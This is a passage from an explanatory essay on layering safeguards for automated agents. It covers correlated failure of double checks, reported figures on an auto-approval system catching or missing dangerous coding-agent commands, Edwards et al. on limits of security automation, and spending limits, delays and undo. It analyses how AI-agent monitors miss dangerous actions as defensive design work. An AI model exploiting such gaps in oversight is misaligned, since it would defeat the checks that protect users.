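Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a shared cause defeats both checks. For example, the user may believe that a thief's address is Bob's. They enter the address, and when the wallet shows it to them again, they confirm it. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, so outside these cases it misses the other 5 points out of 95, or about 5.3 per cent. If those errors are independent, the joint miss rate is

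0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3 per cent. The second check has cut the misses roughly in half instead of by nine-tenths.

Extra checks also add false blocks, because any one of them can stop an action. If each wrongly stops 2 per cent of intended actions, two independent checks wrongly stop about 4 per cent (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). A third check of the same kind would raise this to about 6 per cent. If the shared cause defeated it too, it would reduce the misses only from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent.

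The sender could instead phone Bob on a number they already have and read out the address. Bob could tell them if it was wrong, whereas another confirmation screen would only show them the address they already believe is correct.

The study of paid testers provides real data for a rough calculation of this kind. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of the 116 it allowed. Both together would therefore have missed 110, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The errors overlapped slightly, but the testers would have added little mainly because they missed 910 commands themselves. A second check has to be reasonably accurate as well as independent.

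### Limits, delays and undo

Long before coding agents existed, *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (Edwards, Poole and Stoll, 2007) defined security automation as any technology that takes security decisions away from the user. It argued that such automation has inherent limits even when it works perfectly, because the right decision often depends on social circumstances that nobody can describe in advance.

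A system called P3P let people state in advance what personal information websites could have. In ordinary life, people reveal things gradually as they get to know someone, and they make exceptions, which a fixed list of preferences can't allow for. In a study of one organisation, people sometimes left emails unencrypted because they feared that colleagues would think them paranoid. A program that knew only how sensitive a message was would have misjudged what they wanted.

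More flexible systems try to infer what suits the situation, but Edwards and colleagues warn that when the inference is wrong, users may not understand what has happened. They also point out that automated decisions reflect the values of whoever wrote the policy, which may differ from those of the people affected by it.

The coding-agent results support part of this argument. Whether an agent may delete a file often depended on who owned it and how the user's team divided its work, and checkers did badly until somebody stated the rule. But automation also has to be compared with how well people decide without it, and the paid testers, who made the decisions themselves, approved most of the dangerous commands. Edwards and colleagues accept that automation has a role, and their argument better supports limiting what it decides than returning every decision to the user.

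Spending limits, delays and undo avoid much of the difficulty because they don't depend on judging whether an action was intended. If a user limits a shopping agent to £200 a day, it can't lose more than that, even if it misunderstands every request. But the limit is crude, and would block a £900 flight the user wanted while allowing a £150 coat they didn't. People may also set a limit and forget about it, which Edwards and colleagues describe as common with security settings.

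A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. The DAO's code held the stolen money in a separate fund for several weeks before the attacker could take it out. The same delay applied to anyone who left The DAO in this way, whether or not they were stealing. It gave the Ethereum community time to argue about the withdrawals and change the ledger. However, delays also hold up urgent payments, and they achieve nothing if nobody checks the pending transactions.

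Undo lets a system act first and correct mistakes later. Auto mode, for example, lets an agent edit project files without a check because programmers normally keep earlier versions they can restore. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents, using software that can roll back a command if the approver rejects it. YoloFS, one of the systems it tests, blocks nothing. It shows the agent a summary of what each command changed, lets the agent reverse changes, and holds the results in a staging area before handing them to the user.

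Being able to reverse mistakes changes how cautious a safeguard should be. In the earlier bank example, where a miss cost $10,000 and a false block $50, the threshold for blocking was about 1 in 200. Suppose the bank could now recover all but $500 of each unintended transfer. The threshold becomes

50 / (50 + 500) = 1/11

If 2 per cent of a group of transfers are unintended, allowing them costs an average of $10 each and blocking them costs an average of $49, so the bank should let them through.

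Undo works only for effects the system can reverse. It can restore a deleted file but can't take back a password sent to a stranger. It also depends on someone noticing the mistake, which participants in the earlier coding study often failed to do. A spending limit caps the loss whether or not anyone notices.
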